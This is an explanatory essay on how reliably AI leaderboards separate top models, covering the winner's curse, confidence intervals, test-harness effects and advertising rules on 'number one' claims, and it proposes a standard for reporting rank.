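LMArena recommends the expert category for telling the best models apart. Harder questions may well widen the gaps between models, since nearly all of them can answer easy ones. But the category has fewer votes than the full board, so its confidence intervals are wider. Its ranking separates models more reliably only if the gaps grow by more than the intervals do.

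Scale AI's Showdown, formerly called SEAL Showdown, also collects votes, and the company sorts its voters by profession. An analysis on Scale Labs, the company's research site, covered 108,176 prompts from Showdown battles between May 2024 and November 2025. Scale took each person's latest job title from their résumé and used a language model to assign it to one of 12 professions. A job title is decent evidence of expertise, but an accountant on Showdown may ask about subjects outside accounting, such as travel or health.

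APEX-Accounting is more like a professional exam. Mercor, which sells expert-made training data, built it with the finance software company Ramp (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, *APEX-Accounting*, 2026). Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, created 160 tasks, such as month-end account reconciliation, set in ten invented companies. They split the grading of each task into an average of 13.7 yes-or-no criteria, and a model's score is the share of criteria it meets. The leaderboard shows 95% confidence intervals, which the researchers calculated by bootstrapping the tasks.

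The models' answers are marked by an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rather than by the experts. To check its marking, three experts marked the same 1,687 criteria, and the AI grader agreed with their majority verdict on 97.1% of them. Pairs of experts agreed with each other 92.8% of the time on average.

An AI grader isn't always such a good substitute for experts. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) found that experts' verdicts put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first on AgentRewardBench, a test of agents that use websites, while GPT-4o mini's verdicts put GPT-4o first. GPT-4o mini overestimated the agents' success rate by 7.9 percentage points. An automatic check erred the other way and failed 42% of the attempts that experts had judged successful. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o had similar success rates by the experts' verdicts, at 30.0% and 27.6%, so a small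 error was enough to swap them.

### The winner's curse across a whole board

A developer that publishes only the luckiest of its private variants inflates its score. Ranking models by score has a similar effect, even if every developer enters only one model. Every score is partly luck, so among equally good models, luck has raised the scores of those near the top and lowered the scores of those near the bottom. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) calls this rank-induced bias. Its effect on first place is the winner's curse. Keeping the test private doesn't prevent it, because a model can also be lucky on unseen questions.

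Suppose two models would solve 50.0% and 50.5% of all possible tasks, and both are tested on 500 of them. Xu and colleagues found that the worse model would win 43% of such tests. The winner's score would be about 1.2 points too high on average, more than twice the real difference between the models. If the real difference were 10 points, the better model would nearly always win, and the winner's score would be less than 0.01 points too high on average.

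To estimate the inflation at every place on a real board, Xu and colleagues developed the Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report, or RULER. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 systems and 500 tasks, the steps are:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, with repeats.
2. Rank all 173 systems by their scores on those tasks.
3. For each place, take the system that holds it and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample.
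4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences for each place.
5. Multiply the averages by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a sample of 268 tasks contains more luck than the full test.

On average, the system that came first in a sample scored about 1.5 points higher on that sample than on the full test. Multiplying this gap by 0.73 gives an inflation of about 1.1 points for first place. Two systems tied for first on the real board, and averaging the corrections for first and second place gives 0.9 points for each.

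RULER draws fewer than 500 tasks because full-size samples would make chance differences in the original results look real, the same problem that makes bootstrapped ranks too precise. In smaller samples, random variation from the new draw outweighs those chance differences, but it also makes real differences harder to see.

The samples also show how often each system held each place. RULER's rank interval covers the middle 80% of those places, whereas the rank intervals of Neuhof and Benjamini come from tests on pairs of models. RULER then sorts the systems into tiers by going down the board and adding systems to a tier as long as at least one place lies inside all of their intervals.

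Xu and colleagues checked the score correction by splitting the tasks of 14 tests in half, choosing the winner on one half and measuring its score on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It can also subtract too much, as in the example with a 10-point gap, where it took off 0.18 points when almost no correction was needed.

### How firm first place was on SWE-bench Verified

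Xu and colleagues used the board of 27 February 2026, on which each entry combines a model with the software that runs it. Two entries tied for first with 396 of the 500 tasks, and third place had 394. These are five of the top seven entries:

| Place | Software and model | Score | Correction | 80% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | live-SWE with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | −0.90 | 1–6 |
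| 1–2 | Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | −0.90 | 1–6 |
| 3 | TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | −0.60 | 1–7 |
| 4 | live-SWE with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | −0.69 | 2–13 |
| 5–7 | mini-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus | 76.8% | −0.63 | 3–16 |

The correction lowers the two leaders to 78.3% and third place to 78.2%. In the samples, the leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third entry 26.4%. The test therefore gives almost no reason to prefer any of the three over the others.

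The top tier contains 13 entries because the intervals of all 13 include sixth place. Only the first three of the top seven have intervals that include first place, so not all 13 could be first. A more cautious analyst who used 95% intervals instead of 80% ones would get a top tier of 24 entries.

The 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects, and a system that suits one project's code may score better on many tasks at once. When Xu and colleagues allowed scores on all of a project's tasks to rise and fall together, the estimated inflation hardly changed, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to four. They treat this as a stress test, since 12 projects are too few for a reliable estimate. This analysis also didn't use the smaller samples, which probably explains some of the shrinkage.

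During 2025 the top score on the board rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of the 13 gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a record only if their lead is larger than the inflation. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it doesn't test any particular record, because the previous record was inflated too, so some of the luck cancels out, and because the 0.9-point figure comes from the February 2026 board, not the boards on which developers set those records.

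Huang used a different method and also found the top of the board mostly unsettled. Huang gave the 12 projects equal weight and counted a lead only if it was at least 2 points and its 95% interval excluded zero. Of the 45 pairs in the top ten, 39 did not meet this standard. After an adjustment for testing all 45 pairs at once, none of the intervals excluded zero. Equal weights also put TRAE ahead of live-SWE with Claude 4.5 Opus, by 78.0% to 76.8%. But they make scores noisier, because a project with few tasks counts as much as a large one, so leads are harder to confirm in Huang's test than they would be with the published scores.

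### Results on other tests

Xu and colleagues applied RULER to 14 leaderboards in all, with data from between August 2024 and April 2026. The correction to first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was above 1 point on seven boards. On 12 of the 14, the top tier had more than one entry. The table shows seven of them:

| Test | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
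| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The largest corrections were on the two boards with only 50 tasks, but the gaps between entries also matter. The telecom test had a clear leader with only 114 tasks, while the top two entries on WildBench, a much longer test, were too close to separate.

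Adding tasks reduces the inflation slowly because the inflation, like sampling error, shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. SWE-bench Verified would therefore need about 2,500 tasks to cut the inflation of the first-place score to half a point, and about 63,000 to cut it to a tenth. A board that depends on real problem reports from software projects can't grow that much, so developers' smallest record gains will still be small enough to be explained by luck.

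### Why the order on APEX-Accounting is mostly firm

Benchek and colleagues compared all 36 pairs of the nine models on APEX-Accounting and found significant differences in 34 of them after correcting for multiple comparisons. The other two pairs were models with adjacent ranks. Muse Spark 1.1 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 5.1, and GLM-5.2 led Grok 4.5 by 1.9 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 5.4.

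A test with only 160 tasks could do this partly because the researchers compared the models task by task. Hard tasks lower both models' scores and easy ones raise them, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out in the difference. If the scores of Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol were independent, the gap between them would have a margin of error of about 5.3 points. This pairing reduced the margin to about 4 points, which would otherwise have required about 80% more tasks. Claude Fable 5's first place depended on pairing, because its 3.8-point lead over Muse Spark 1.1 would not have been significant without it.

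Partial credit also helped, because counting criteria separately makes use of partly correct answers. Claude Fable 5 met every criterion in just 9.5% of its attempts, compared with 8.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.7% for Muse Spark 1.1, and the intervals for these figures overlap almost completely. The researchers also averaged three attempts per task, which reduced the effect of luck.

The spacing of the models probably mattered most. Scores on APEX-Accounting ranged from 24.4% to 56.4%, with an average gap of 4 points between neighbouring models, while the top seven entries on SWE-bench Verified were within 2.4 points of each other. Other boards can copy the pairing, partial credit and repeated attempts, but not the gaps, which would shrink on APEX-Accounting too if every developer entered ten versions of its model.

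The correction for multiple comparisons, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, was fairly lenient. It aims to keep false findings to 5% of the differences it accepts, so one or two of the 34 may be wrong. The stricter Bonferroni correction would have rejected at least three more of the 36 differences, including Claude Fable 5's lead over Muse Spark 1.1.

First place also depended on the measure. Claude Fable 5 met the most criteria on average. Muse Spark 1.1 fully solved the most tasks at least once in eight attempts (21.5%), and GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved the most tasks in all eight (2.6%). The last two leads were well within the margins of error, but each model's developer could have cited its first place.

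The intervals also don't account for how the researchers chose the tasks. They started with 599 candidates and kept the companies on which three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worst. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are on the leaderboard, so they may rank lower than they would on an unfiltered set. Benchek and colleagues reply that newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI still came first and third. This is reassuring about first place, but less so about the rank of Claude Opus 4.8, which was only 3.7 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

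### How test settings change the order

A confidence interval based on resampled tasks assumes that the test settings stay the same. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) varied them. Twelve downloadable models answered 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 combinations of settings that a reasonable tester might use. In 24 of them, the model wrote its answer, and Parupudi varied the order of the options and the format of the prompt. In the other two, a program picked the option the model gave the highest probability.

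Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89% on the same questions, depending on the combination of settings. On average, 85% of a model's correct answers under the standard settings became wrong under at least one other combination. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one combination, including Mixtral 8x7B, which was 11th under the standard settings.

The 85% is a worst-case figure. An answer counts as unstable if it changes under any one of 25 alternatives, so adding more alternatives could only raise the figure. Much of the effect also comes from the two combinations based on probabilities, which some testers would reject for chat models. Mixtral 8x7B won only under one of these two, by three questions.

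But first place also changed without them. With two prompts that differed only in how they labelled the options, Gemma 4 31B came first when the labels were letters and Qwen3 14B when they were digits, in all six orders of the options. With another prompt, which also used letters but asked outright for the answer's letter, Gemma 4 31B came first in four of the six orders and Qwen3 14B in two. Some of the change may come from answers that the program couldn't read, since the study didn't separate these from wrong ones, but either way the choice of labels changed which model ranked first.

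Parupudi also reports that neighbouring models are tied on the questions that both answer consistently, and concludes that the order comes from the unstable questions. This does less to discredit the rankings than it seems to, because a consistent question can separate two models only if one is right under all 26 combinations and the other wrong under all 26. That will rarely happen when the models have similar ability, so a real but moderate advantage would show up mainly on the unstable questions. The study also covers only multiple-choice tests and none of the best commercial models, so it can't show how much settings matter elsewhere.

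### The software around an agent

Scores on agent leaderboards also depend on the software around the model. Claude 4.5 Opus appears three times in the top seven on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 79.2%, 79.2% and 76.8% depending on that software and how much effort the model used. The 2.4-point spread among these entries is six times the gap between first and third place.

Benchek and colleagues retested eight of their nine models with software modelled on Ramp's own system. Grok 4.5's score rose from 40.8% to 48.3%, and it overtook GLM-5.2. No other model's score changed significantly, so readers can't adjust for better software by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

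Spending limits had a larger effect. With a limit of $1 per task, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.2%, the best of the five models in that experiment, and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8%. With a limit of $50, Claude Fable 5 scored 55.2%, less than 4 points ahead of Muse Spark 1.1, but it cost an average of $32.36 per attempt, compared with $5.25 for Muse Spark 1.1. Huang found a similarly wide range on tau2-bench, a test of simulated customer service, where OpenAI's o4-mini scored between 42% and 99% on telecom tasks depending on how the testers ran it.

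Systems on a leaderboard may also receive different information. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven published systems that write reviews of biomedical research. A standard statistical analysis found a winner in 14 of the 21 pairs, but only the top system had received the bibliography of the human-written review used as the reference answer. Han and colleagues refused to rank 11 pairs whose inputs or underlying models didn't match, including seven of the 14 in which the standard analysis had found a winner.

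They illustrate the problem with two invented writing programs. Program A's score is 0.8 times the share of the relevant papers it receives, and program B's is 0.5 times that share. If A receives 20% of the papers and B receives 40%, B wins by 0.20 to 0.16, although A would win if both received the same share. Testing them on more tasks would measure B's lead more precisely, but the lead would still be misleading. Han and colleagues' system did well in the ranking they produced, so they have an interest in its rules, but the unequal bibliographies would be a problem under any rules.

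### When a board changes its definitions

Arena's agent board, launched on 4 June 2026, uses signals from real sessions, such as how often people download the resulting files or express disapproval. Arena has to define each signal, and it changed two of them in the autumn:

| Signal | Earlier definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Steerability, changed 30 September | Whether the model fixed a mistake right after a user's correction | How the model did on every turn that Arena can judge, including those that needed no correction |
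| Bash Recovery, renamed Bash Reliability on 12 October | How many turns the model took to recover from a failed command | How many failures the model had per command |

Bash is a program that runs typed commands. Suppose agent A fails on one command in 100 and takes three turns to recover, while agent B fails on 20 in 100 and takes one turn to recover from each failure. B would have ranked higher under the earlier definition, but A would rank higher under the new one. Arena also replaced its fixed rules for detecting failed commands with an AI judge, because the rules had counted some harmless results as failures and missed some real failures. After the October change, Arena reported that "many models have shifted".

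Both new definitions are easier to defend than the earlier ones, which gave models no credit for avoiding mistakes. But Arena justified the Steerability change partly by saying that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections and that the old score didn't reflect this advantage. If a platform revises a measure because strong models don't score well enough on it, their later high scores are weaker evidence that they are strong.

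Confidence intervals don't cover such changes, because they describe what would happen with more sessions under the same definition. A developer that claimed first place for Steerability on 29 September and one that claimed it on 1 October would have been citing different measures with the same name. Arena announced both changes, gave its reasons, and promised to publish older scores recalculated under the new definitions. Readers can use the recalculated scores to tell whether a model's rank changed because of the definition or because of newer rivals.

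### Which designs give firm orders, and what experts can't settle

A leaderboard ranks models most reliably when its tasks are hard enough to separate their scores but still have answers that experts agree on. These two aims can conflict, because experts often disagree on the answers to the hardest questions.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) examines tests in which a model picks the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. Three professional lexicographers reviewed the hard questions separately, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.537. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The accountants who checked the APEX-Accounting grader reached 0.857, probably because a criterion such as an exact dollar amount requires less judgement.

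Errors in the answer key also matter more as models improve. The best models get about 95% of the word-meaning questions right. Philippov and colleagues changed 211 answers and removed 56 questions from a set that other researchers had already corrected. A model that answers a mislabelled question correctly is marked wrong. Two models that score 95.0% and 95.4% on 1,000 questions are four questions apart, so a few wrong labels could decide which ranks first.

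Even with the corrected answers, the test couldn't separate the top three families of models. Merging meanings that are hard to tell apart raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy, but higher accuracy leaves less room for the best models to differ. Experts can make sure that a test rewards the right answers, but if the leading models give nearly the same number of right answers, their order will still depend on luck.

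## How a claim about rank should be reported

Most launch posts could make their rank claims accurate by adding a sentence or two, since the leaderboard already shows most of the missing facts. In 2026, researchers made three proposals for reporting test results, and advertisers in the United States and Britain have long had to support claims to be "number one".

### Three proposals from researchers

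The usual claim about rank in research papers is "state of the art", meaning better than all earlier work. At major AI conferences, the phrase often appears in more than 30% of abstracts. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, argues that readers take it to mean more than the best average score. They may also expect the lead to be large enough to matter, to appear on most tasks and to remain after small changes to the test.

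Oh checked these expectations on ten public leaderboards by comparing every pair among the top models, usually 20 per board. A lead failed if any of these was true:

- The average gap was no more than 0.2 standard deviations of the gap from task to task.
- The leader won on no more than 60% of the tasks.
- Removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer could reverse the order.

Between 39% and 75% of the pairs on each board failed at least one test. A pair can fail even if its order is right, because the last test removes the tasks that most favour the leader. On MMLU, a lead fails if it disappears without the 11 subjects, out of 57, that favour the leader most. An ordinary significance test found a significant difference in 75% of the pairs on that board. Oh's results are better evidence that leads are often uneven across tasks than that they are often due to luck.

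Oh proposes a remedy that would take little effort. Authors would write "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of "state-of-the-art", and give the size of the gap and the share of tasks won. Reviewers would check that the wording matched the numbers, and conferences would add a question about it to their submission checklists.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) addresses missing information rather than wording. Its website shows which collection, test, section and measure each score comes from. For example, GPT-5's "0.994 on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 test, in a collection from Artificial Analysis. The card also shows who reported the score, how well the test is documented, whether anyone could repeat the run, and whether different testers got similar results. Where a setting is missing, non-specialists see a sentence such as "How this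 model was prompted during testing is not documented."

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run. For the 180 combinations of model and test that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

Even a complete card wouldn't show whether first place was a statistical tie. The site flags scores from different testers when they differ by more than 5%, but it doesn't account for sampling error.

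Huang proposes a procedure for leaderboards of AI agents that does test whether one entry beats another. The analyst first states which mix of tasks counts, who or what judges success, how large a gap matters and how to calculate the uncertainty. Each pair then gets the first label that applies:

1. **Unsupported:** one agent has no results on some of the tasks that count.
2. **Verifier-sensitive:** experts and an automatic judge pick different winners.
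3. **Underpowered:** the interval on the gap includes zero, or the gap is too small to matter.
4. **Target-sensitive:** the conclusion depends on the mix of tasks.
5. **Stable:** none of these problems applies.

In simulations where Huang knew the right label, the procedure found it 96–100% of the time. It labeled only five of the 45 pairs in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified as stable. It labeled all 66 pairs in the top 12 of Open Agent as stable, although that board's data were too coarse to calculate the uncertainty from individual tasks. "Underpowered" is an unfortunate name for a label because it also covers gaps that are precisely measured but trivial, and more data wouldn't change those.

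Of the three proposals, only *Evaluation Cards* describes a working system. Thirty organizations have contributed results to it, but that doesn't mean they report their own scores this way. Reuel and colleagues also describe work to integrate it with Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and contacts with government AI institutes in the United States and Britain. Oh and Huang name no conference or leaderboard that has adopted their proposals. None of the three proposals would require a developer to reveal how many private variants it had tested.

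### What the owner of a test can demand

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes MLPerf, a test that measures how fast computer systems run AI tasks. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that cites a result to name the organization that submitted it, the test and its version, and the system tested. A legible footnote must give the source and the date of retrieval. If MLCommons hasn't reviewed the result, the word "unverified" must appear next to every score.

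MLCommons can enforce this because it owns the MLPerf trademark. Anyone, including a competitor, may report a violation, and the company that published the material then has three business days to take it down. MLCommons may also name the company publicly or bar it from submitting results.

MLCommons has stricter rules for its safety test. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to publicize only official results, not results from practice tests. This prevents a company from advertising a lucky practice run, but it also means the public doesn't learn how many practice runs came before the official one. Neither set of guidelines requires a margin of error.

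Arena could attach similar conditions to the use of its name, and the same conditions would then apply to every developer that cites it.

### Binding law in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive advertising. Under an FTC policy statement (1984), a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. If the ad uses words like "tests prove", the company needs at least the level of evidence it advertises. It also needs support for anything consumers could reasonably take the ad to imply.

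A developer can easily support "first on Arena" as a statement about the leaderboard on a particular day. But if consumers reasonably understood it to mean "the best AI model", the developer would also need evidence for that, and Arena votes alone would be weak evidence.

The closest case on an AI product is the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, a complaint against a maker of facial recognition software. IntelliVision told business customers that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC compared this claim with public test results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory. On one measure of error, IntelliVision's programs weren't among the 100 best as of 19 December 2023.

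Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reported that the company settled and that the FTC finalized its order in January 2025. The FTC approved the order 5–0. IntelliVision may no longer make claims about its software's accuracy without competent and reliable testing to support them.

In this case, the FTC used a public ranking to challenge an advertising claim. The case also shows why a claim should name the category. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that an older IntelliVision program placed 74th and 95th in two categories of a different test by the same laboratory, so "in the top 100" was true on one test and false on another. But the order binds only IntelliVision, which ranked far from the top, and it doesn't settle whether a developer with the highest score must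 disclose a statistical tie.

### Self-regulation in the United States

American companies mostly dispute "number one" claims before the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs. NAD's decisions, and those of the board that hears appeals, aren't legally binding. If an advertiser refuses to take part or comply, BBB National Programs refers the matter to the FTC, which reaches its own decision.

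Several NAD cases resemble disputes about leaderboards. Faegre Drinker's *Remember What It Takes to be "Number One"* (2026) describes one in which a rival challenged Nanit for calling its product the "#1 baby monitor" without citing sales data near the claim. Mondaq's *How Do You Substantiate a #1 Claim?* describes another, in which a pension company called itself number one on a payroll platform because it had the most customers there. Its rival objected that more customers had chosen the rival's plans in 2025. Each of the two companies could call itself number one by a different measure, just as Kimi K3's developer could cite either first place in front-end code or 11th place overall.

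Naming an outside tester doesn't always make a claim acceptable. BBB National Programs' *T-Mobile Appeals National Advertising Division Recommendation to Discontinue Claims* (2021) reported that NAD had recommended that T-Mobile stop claiming the most reliable 5G network "according to" the testing company umlaut, which had collected data from people's phones. But Cox successfully defended the words "Unbeatable 5G Reliability", according to Telecompetitor's *Watchdog Upholds Cox Mobile Ad Claims Against Challenge from AT&T*. Cox's ads named the tester, the country and the half-year of the measurements. "Unbeatable" is also a more modest claim than "most reliable", because it is true even if a rival is equally good.

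AT&T claimed to have the "best network" based on tests by a company it had a connection with. Next TV's *AT&T Loses 'Best Network' 5G Ad Appeal* reported that the appeal board recommended that AT&T clearly disclose the connection, and that AT&T agreed. By the same reasoning, a developer that buys evaluations from Arena should disclose this when it advertises its rank there.

NAD has also ruled on AI products in cases that didn't involve leaderboards. SafelyYou had advertised that its system was "proven" to reduce falls, but according to Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, the company admitted in its own report that its data couldn't show what had caused the improvement. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes another case, in which NAD recommended changing a claim about an AI product's effect on productivity because the supporting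 study had measured how productive people felt. A developer that cites Arena votes as proof of accuracy makes much the same mistake.

Advertisers usually don't need evidence for vague praise, because people don't take it literally. But *Stay Advised* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, warns that a superlative can become an objective claim of superiority when it appears beside measurable performance claims. Launch posts that praise a model and then list its scores may turn the praise into such a claim.

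### Self-regulation in the United Kingdom

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the British advertising industry's own regulator, applies the CAP Code. The law firm Wiggin notes that the code's ban on misleading ads comes from consumer protection legislation. Advertisers also need evidence for their claims. In *Healthtracker Apps*, for instance, the ASA ruled against ads implying that an app could measure blood pressure when users had to enter the readings themselves.

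Under the Code, an advertiser that compares itself with identifiable competitors must compare relevant features objectively and let people check the result, either by giving the basis in the ad or by directing readers to it. According to CTPA's *ASA Ruling on Comparative Claim* (2025), the ASA ruled against a company that September because the company's website didn't direct consumers to enough information.

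This rule covers Microsoft's headline "ahead of Google, Meta and xAI" if the headline counts as advertising to British consumers. A link to the live leaderboard might not be enough, because the ranking may change within days. A dated copy of the table would let readers check the claim later.

The ASA has also discussed ads for AI assistants in *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*. This is guidance on claims about productivity and companionship, not a ruling about a model's rank.

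| Rules | Status | Possible result of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | US law | FTC complaint and order |
| NAD decisions | US self-regulation | Referral to the FTC |
| CAP Code | UK self-regulation, partly based on consumer law | The ad must not appear again in the same form |
| MLCommons guidelines | Conditions for using a trademark | Removal, public statement or exclusion from future tests |

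### A standard for rank claims

Advertising rules mostly settle whether a company has evidence, and the researchers' proposals settle how to describe it. A standard for leaderboards also needs to cover private testing and payments. The one proposed here has eight items:

| Item | Reason | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Board, category and date | A model can be first in one category and 11th overall, and can lose first place within hours | Developer, platform and journalist |
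| Exact model and setting, and whether it is the released one | Customers may get a version that ranks much lower | Developer; the platform knows what it tested, and a journalist can check what is available |
| Score, gap to the nearest rivals, and margins of error | A rank doesn't show the size of a lead or whether luck could explain it | All three, if the board publishes margins |
| Rank interval or leading group | Several rivals may be as good or better | Platform; the others can estimate it from published margins |
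| Number of votes or tasks | A model can seem close to first place only because it has few votes | All three |
| Style adjustment | Adjusted and unadjusted scores can have different winners | Platform; the others can copy it |
| Number of private variants and boards tried | Each extra try is another chance to get lucky | Developer; the platform knows only about its own boards, and a journalist can only ask |
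| Payments to the platform | The platform may be ranking its own customer | Developer or platform; a journalist can only ask |

The sentence that makes the claim should include the board, category and date, and whether the lead is larger than luck would explain. It should also mention if the tested version isn't the released one. The remaining items can go in a note directly below. Journalists can already supply most of the list themselves, because Arena publishes scores, margins and votes.

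On a test-based leaderboard, "setting" includes the software around the model, the spending limit and the number of attempts. If a program grades the answers, there is usually no style adjustment to report.

### "First", "tied for first" and "in the leading group"

Oh accepts "ranks first on this benchmark" for any model with the best average score, but admits that readers may take even this as a claim of general superiority. It is safer to write "has the highest score" and keep "first" for a lead that the data support:

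| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Has the highest score" | The published table for the stated date |
| "First" | A clear lead over every rival, after correcting for the number of rivals and private variants |
| "Tied for first with" a named model | The data don't settle the order, and they rule out any gap large enough to matter |
| "In the leading group of" a stated number of models | The data can't separate the model from the one with the highest score |

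"Tied for first" needs more evidence than "in the leading group" because there can be too few votes to detect a difference between two models. Suppose the smallest gap that matters is 10 Arena points, which means the higher-ranked model wins about 51 of every 100 votes. By that standard, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were tied for first in early September 2026, since the gap between them was probably no more than about 8 points.

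Gemini 3.8 Flash was 13±10 points behind Fable 5 on the same board. By Arena's formula, it could still have been first, so it might qualify for the leading group, but it could also have been 23 points behind, which is too far to call a tie.

A claim about rank should include the number of models in the leading group, so that readers can judge how much the place means. Being in a leading group of three is an achievement, but a group of 19, like the top tier on LiveBench's instruction-following test, mainly shows that the test couldn't separate the models.

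### Three claims rewritten

The headline that Gemini 4 models had taken the top three places on Arena's text board needs only one more sentence:

> Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon and Neon had the three highest scores on Arena's text board for 16–22 November 2026. They are in a leading group of four with Meta's Muse Wonder, and the votes don't settle the order within the group.
>
> *Scores and votes: Carbon 1527±10 (4,262), Argon 1520±5 (27,193), Neon 1513±9 (5,555), Muse Wonder 1511±6 (16,158). Arena adjusts its scores for length and formatting.*

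The leading group here is based on comparing all the top ten models with each other. "Tied for first" would be too strong, since Carbon's lead over Muse Wonder was 16±12 points and could have been as large as 28. A journalist could write both paragraphs from the published table. Only Google could add how many private variants it tried, and either Google or Arena could add whether Google pays for evaluations.

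Meta's claim about Llama 4 Maverick has a different problem, because the model that ranked second wasn't the one people could download. On launch day, Meta could have written:

> As of 5 April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation has the second-highest score on LMArena's main board, 1417, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. This version isn't available to download, and LMArena hasn't yet ranked the one we are releasing today.

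The note below would give the number of votes, the margin of error, and the number of private variants, which outsiders had to estimate several weeks later. It would also explain that 1417 was the score before style control, which moved the model down to fifth. Once the released version was ranked 32nd, Meta should have updated the post to say so.

One of the two systems that shared the SWE-bench Verified record in February 2026 could have announced it like this:

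> The live-SWE agent with Claude 4.5 Opus, at medium effort, solved 396 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This is the joint highest score on the board of 27 February 2026. Sonar's agent also solved 396 tasks and TRAE's solved 394, so the results don't settle which of the three is best.
>
> *Score: 79.2%, or 78.3% after a correction for luck. Plausible places: first to sixth (80% interval).*

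The last line uses the RULER method of Xu and colleagues. The developers would still have to add how many configurations they had tried. The wording also attributes the result to the agent and the model together. Anthropic couldn't fairly present it as a claim about Claude alone, because another agent using the same model solved 12 fewer tasks.

### Would anyone read the caveats?

Many people wouldn't read the notes to a claim about rank. Research for the ASA found that consumers generally accept important information being "one click away" in online ads but want key details upfront when the risk is higher, according to Osborne Clarke's *ASA challenges unsubstantiated green claims in travel ads*. People may accept a link without following it, so this finding gives little reason to think that they read notes.

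That is why the claim itself should state the uncertainty. A reader who sees only "joint highest score" still learns about the tie. Reporters can drop such words, as The Next Web did when it described Microsoft's third-place "model family" as a third-place model, but they are less likely to drop them than a footnote. The footnote still helps the few readers who check claims for others, such as journalists, rivals and corporate buyers.

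### Would honest developers lose out?

A developer that writes "in the leading group of four" may get less attention than one that writes "number one". Oh makes the same point about researchers, who compete for publication, and concludes that they can't fix the problem individually. Medicine faced a similar problem with clinical trials and responded with shared reporting standards such as CONSORT, a checklist of what researchers must disclose about how they ran a trial.

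Leaderboards are in a good position to do the same, because a condition for citing Arena's name would apply to honest and boastful developers alike. Competitors would have a reason to report violations, as they already do in advertising, where they brought 106 of the 143 cases that NAD closed in 2025.

Arena may hesitate to impose such a condition on its own customers. MLCommons sets rules for its own members who submit results, so this conflict of interest can be managed. Until Arena acts, journalists are the most likely to use the standard, because they have less to lose than developers do from a more accurate headline.

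### Don't buyers need a single answer?

Buyers can still start from the highest score. Oh accepts that average scores help people find good models but denies that they justify claims of superiority. In Oh's example, a school that wants a chemistry tutor could pick the model with the best MMLU average and find that it is weak at chemistry.

With a leading group, the school would have a short list to try on its own chemistry questions. The leaderboard can still be a sorted list for people who want one name. The standard applies to developers and journalists who present the top of that list as a settled result.

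### Are private tests trade secrets?

Under the standard, a developer reports only how many versions it tested, not their scores or how they work. The timing of the product is also no longer secret by launch day.

Developers might disagree about what counts as a version. A workable rule is to count every model or setting that received a score on the board before the developer chose which one to announce. Versions that a company tested only with its own staff don't need to be counted, because choosing between them on separate data doesn't inflate the later Arena score.

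If a company won't publish even the number, the leaderboard could score the released model only on fresh votes, or the company could keep a dated record and show it to regulators in confidence. The FTC already asks individual companies for their evidence through nonpublic requests. But a confidential record doesn't help people who read the announcement on launch day, so a company that relies on one should write "has the highest score" instead of "first".
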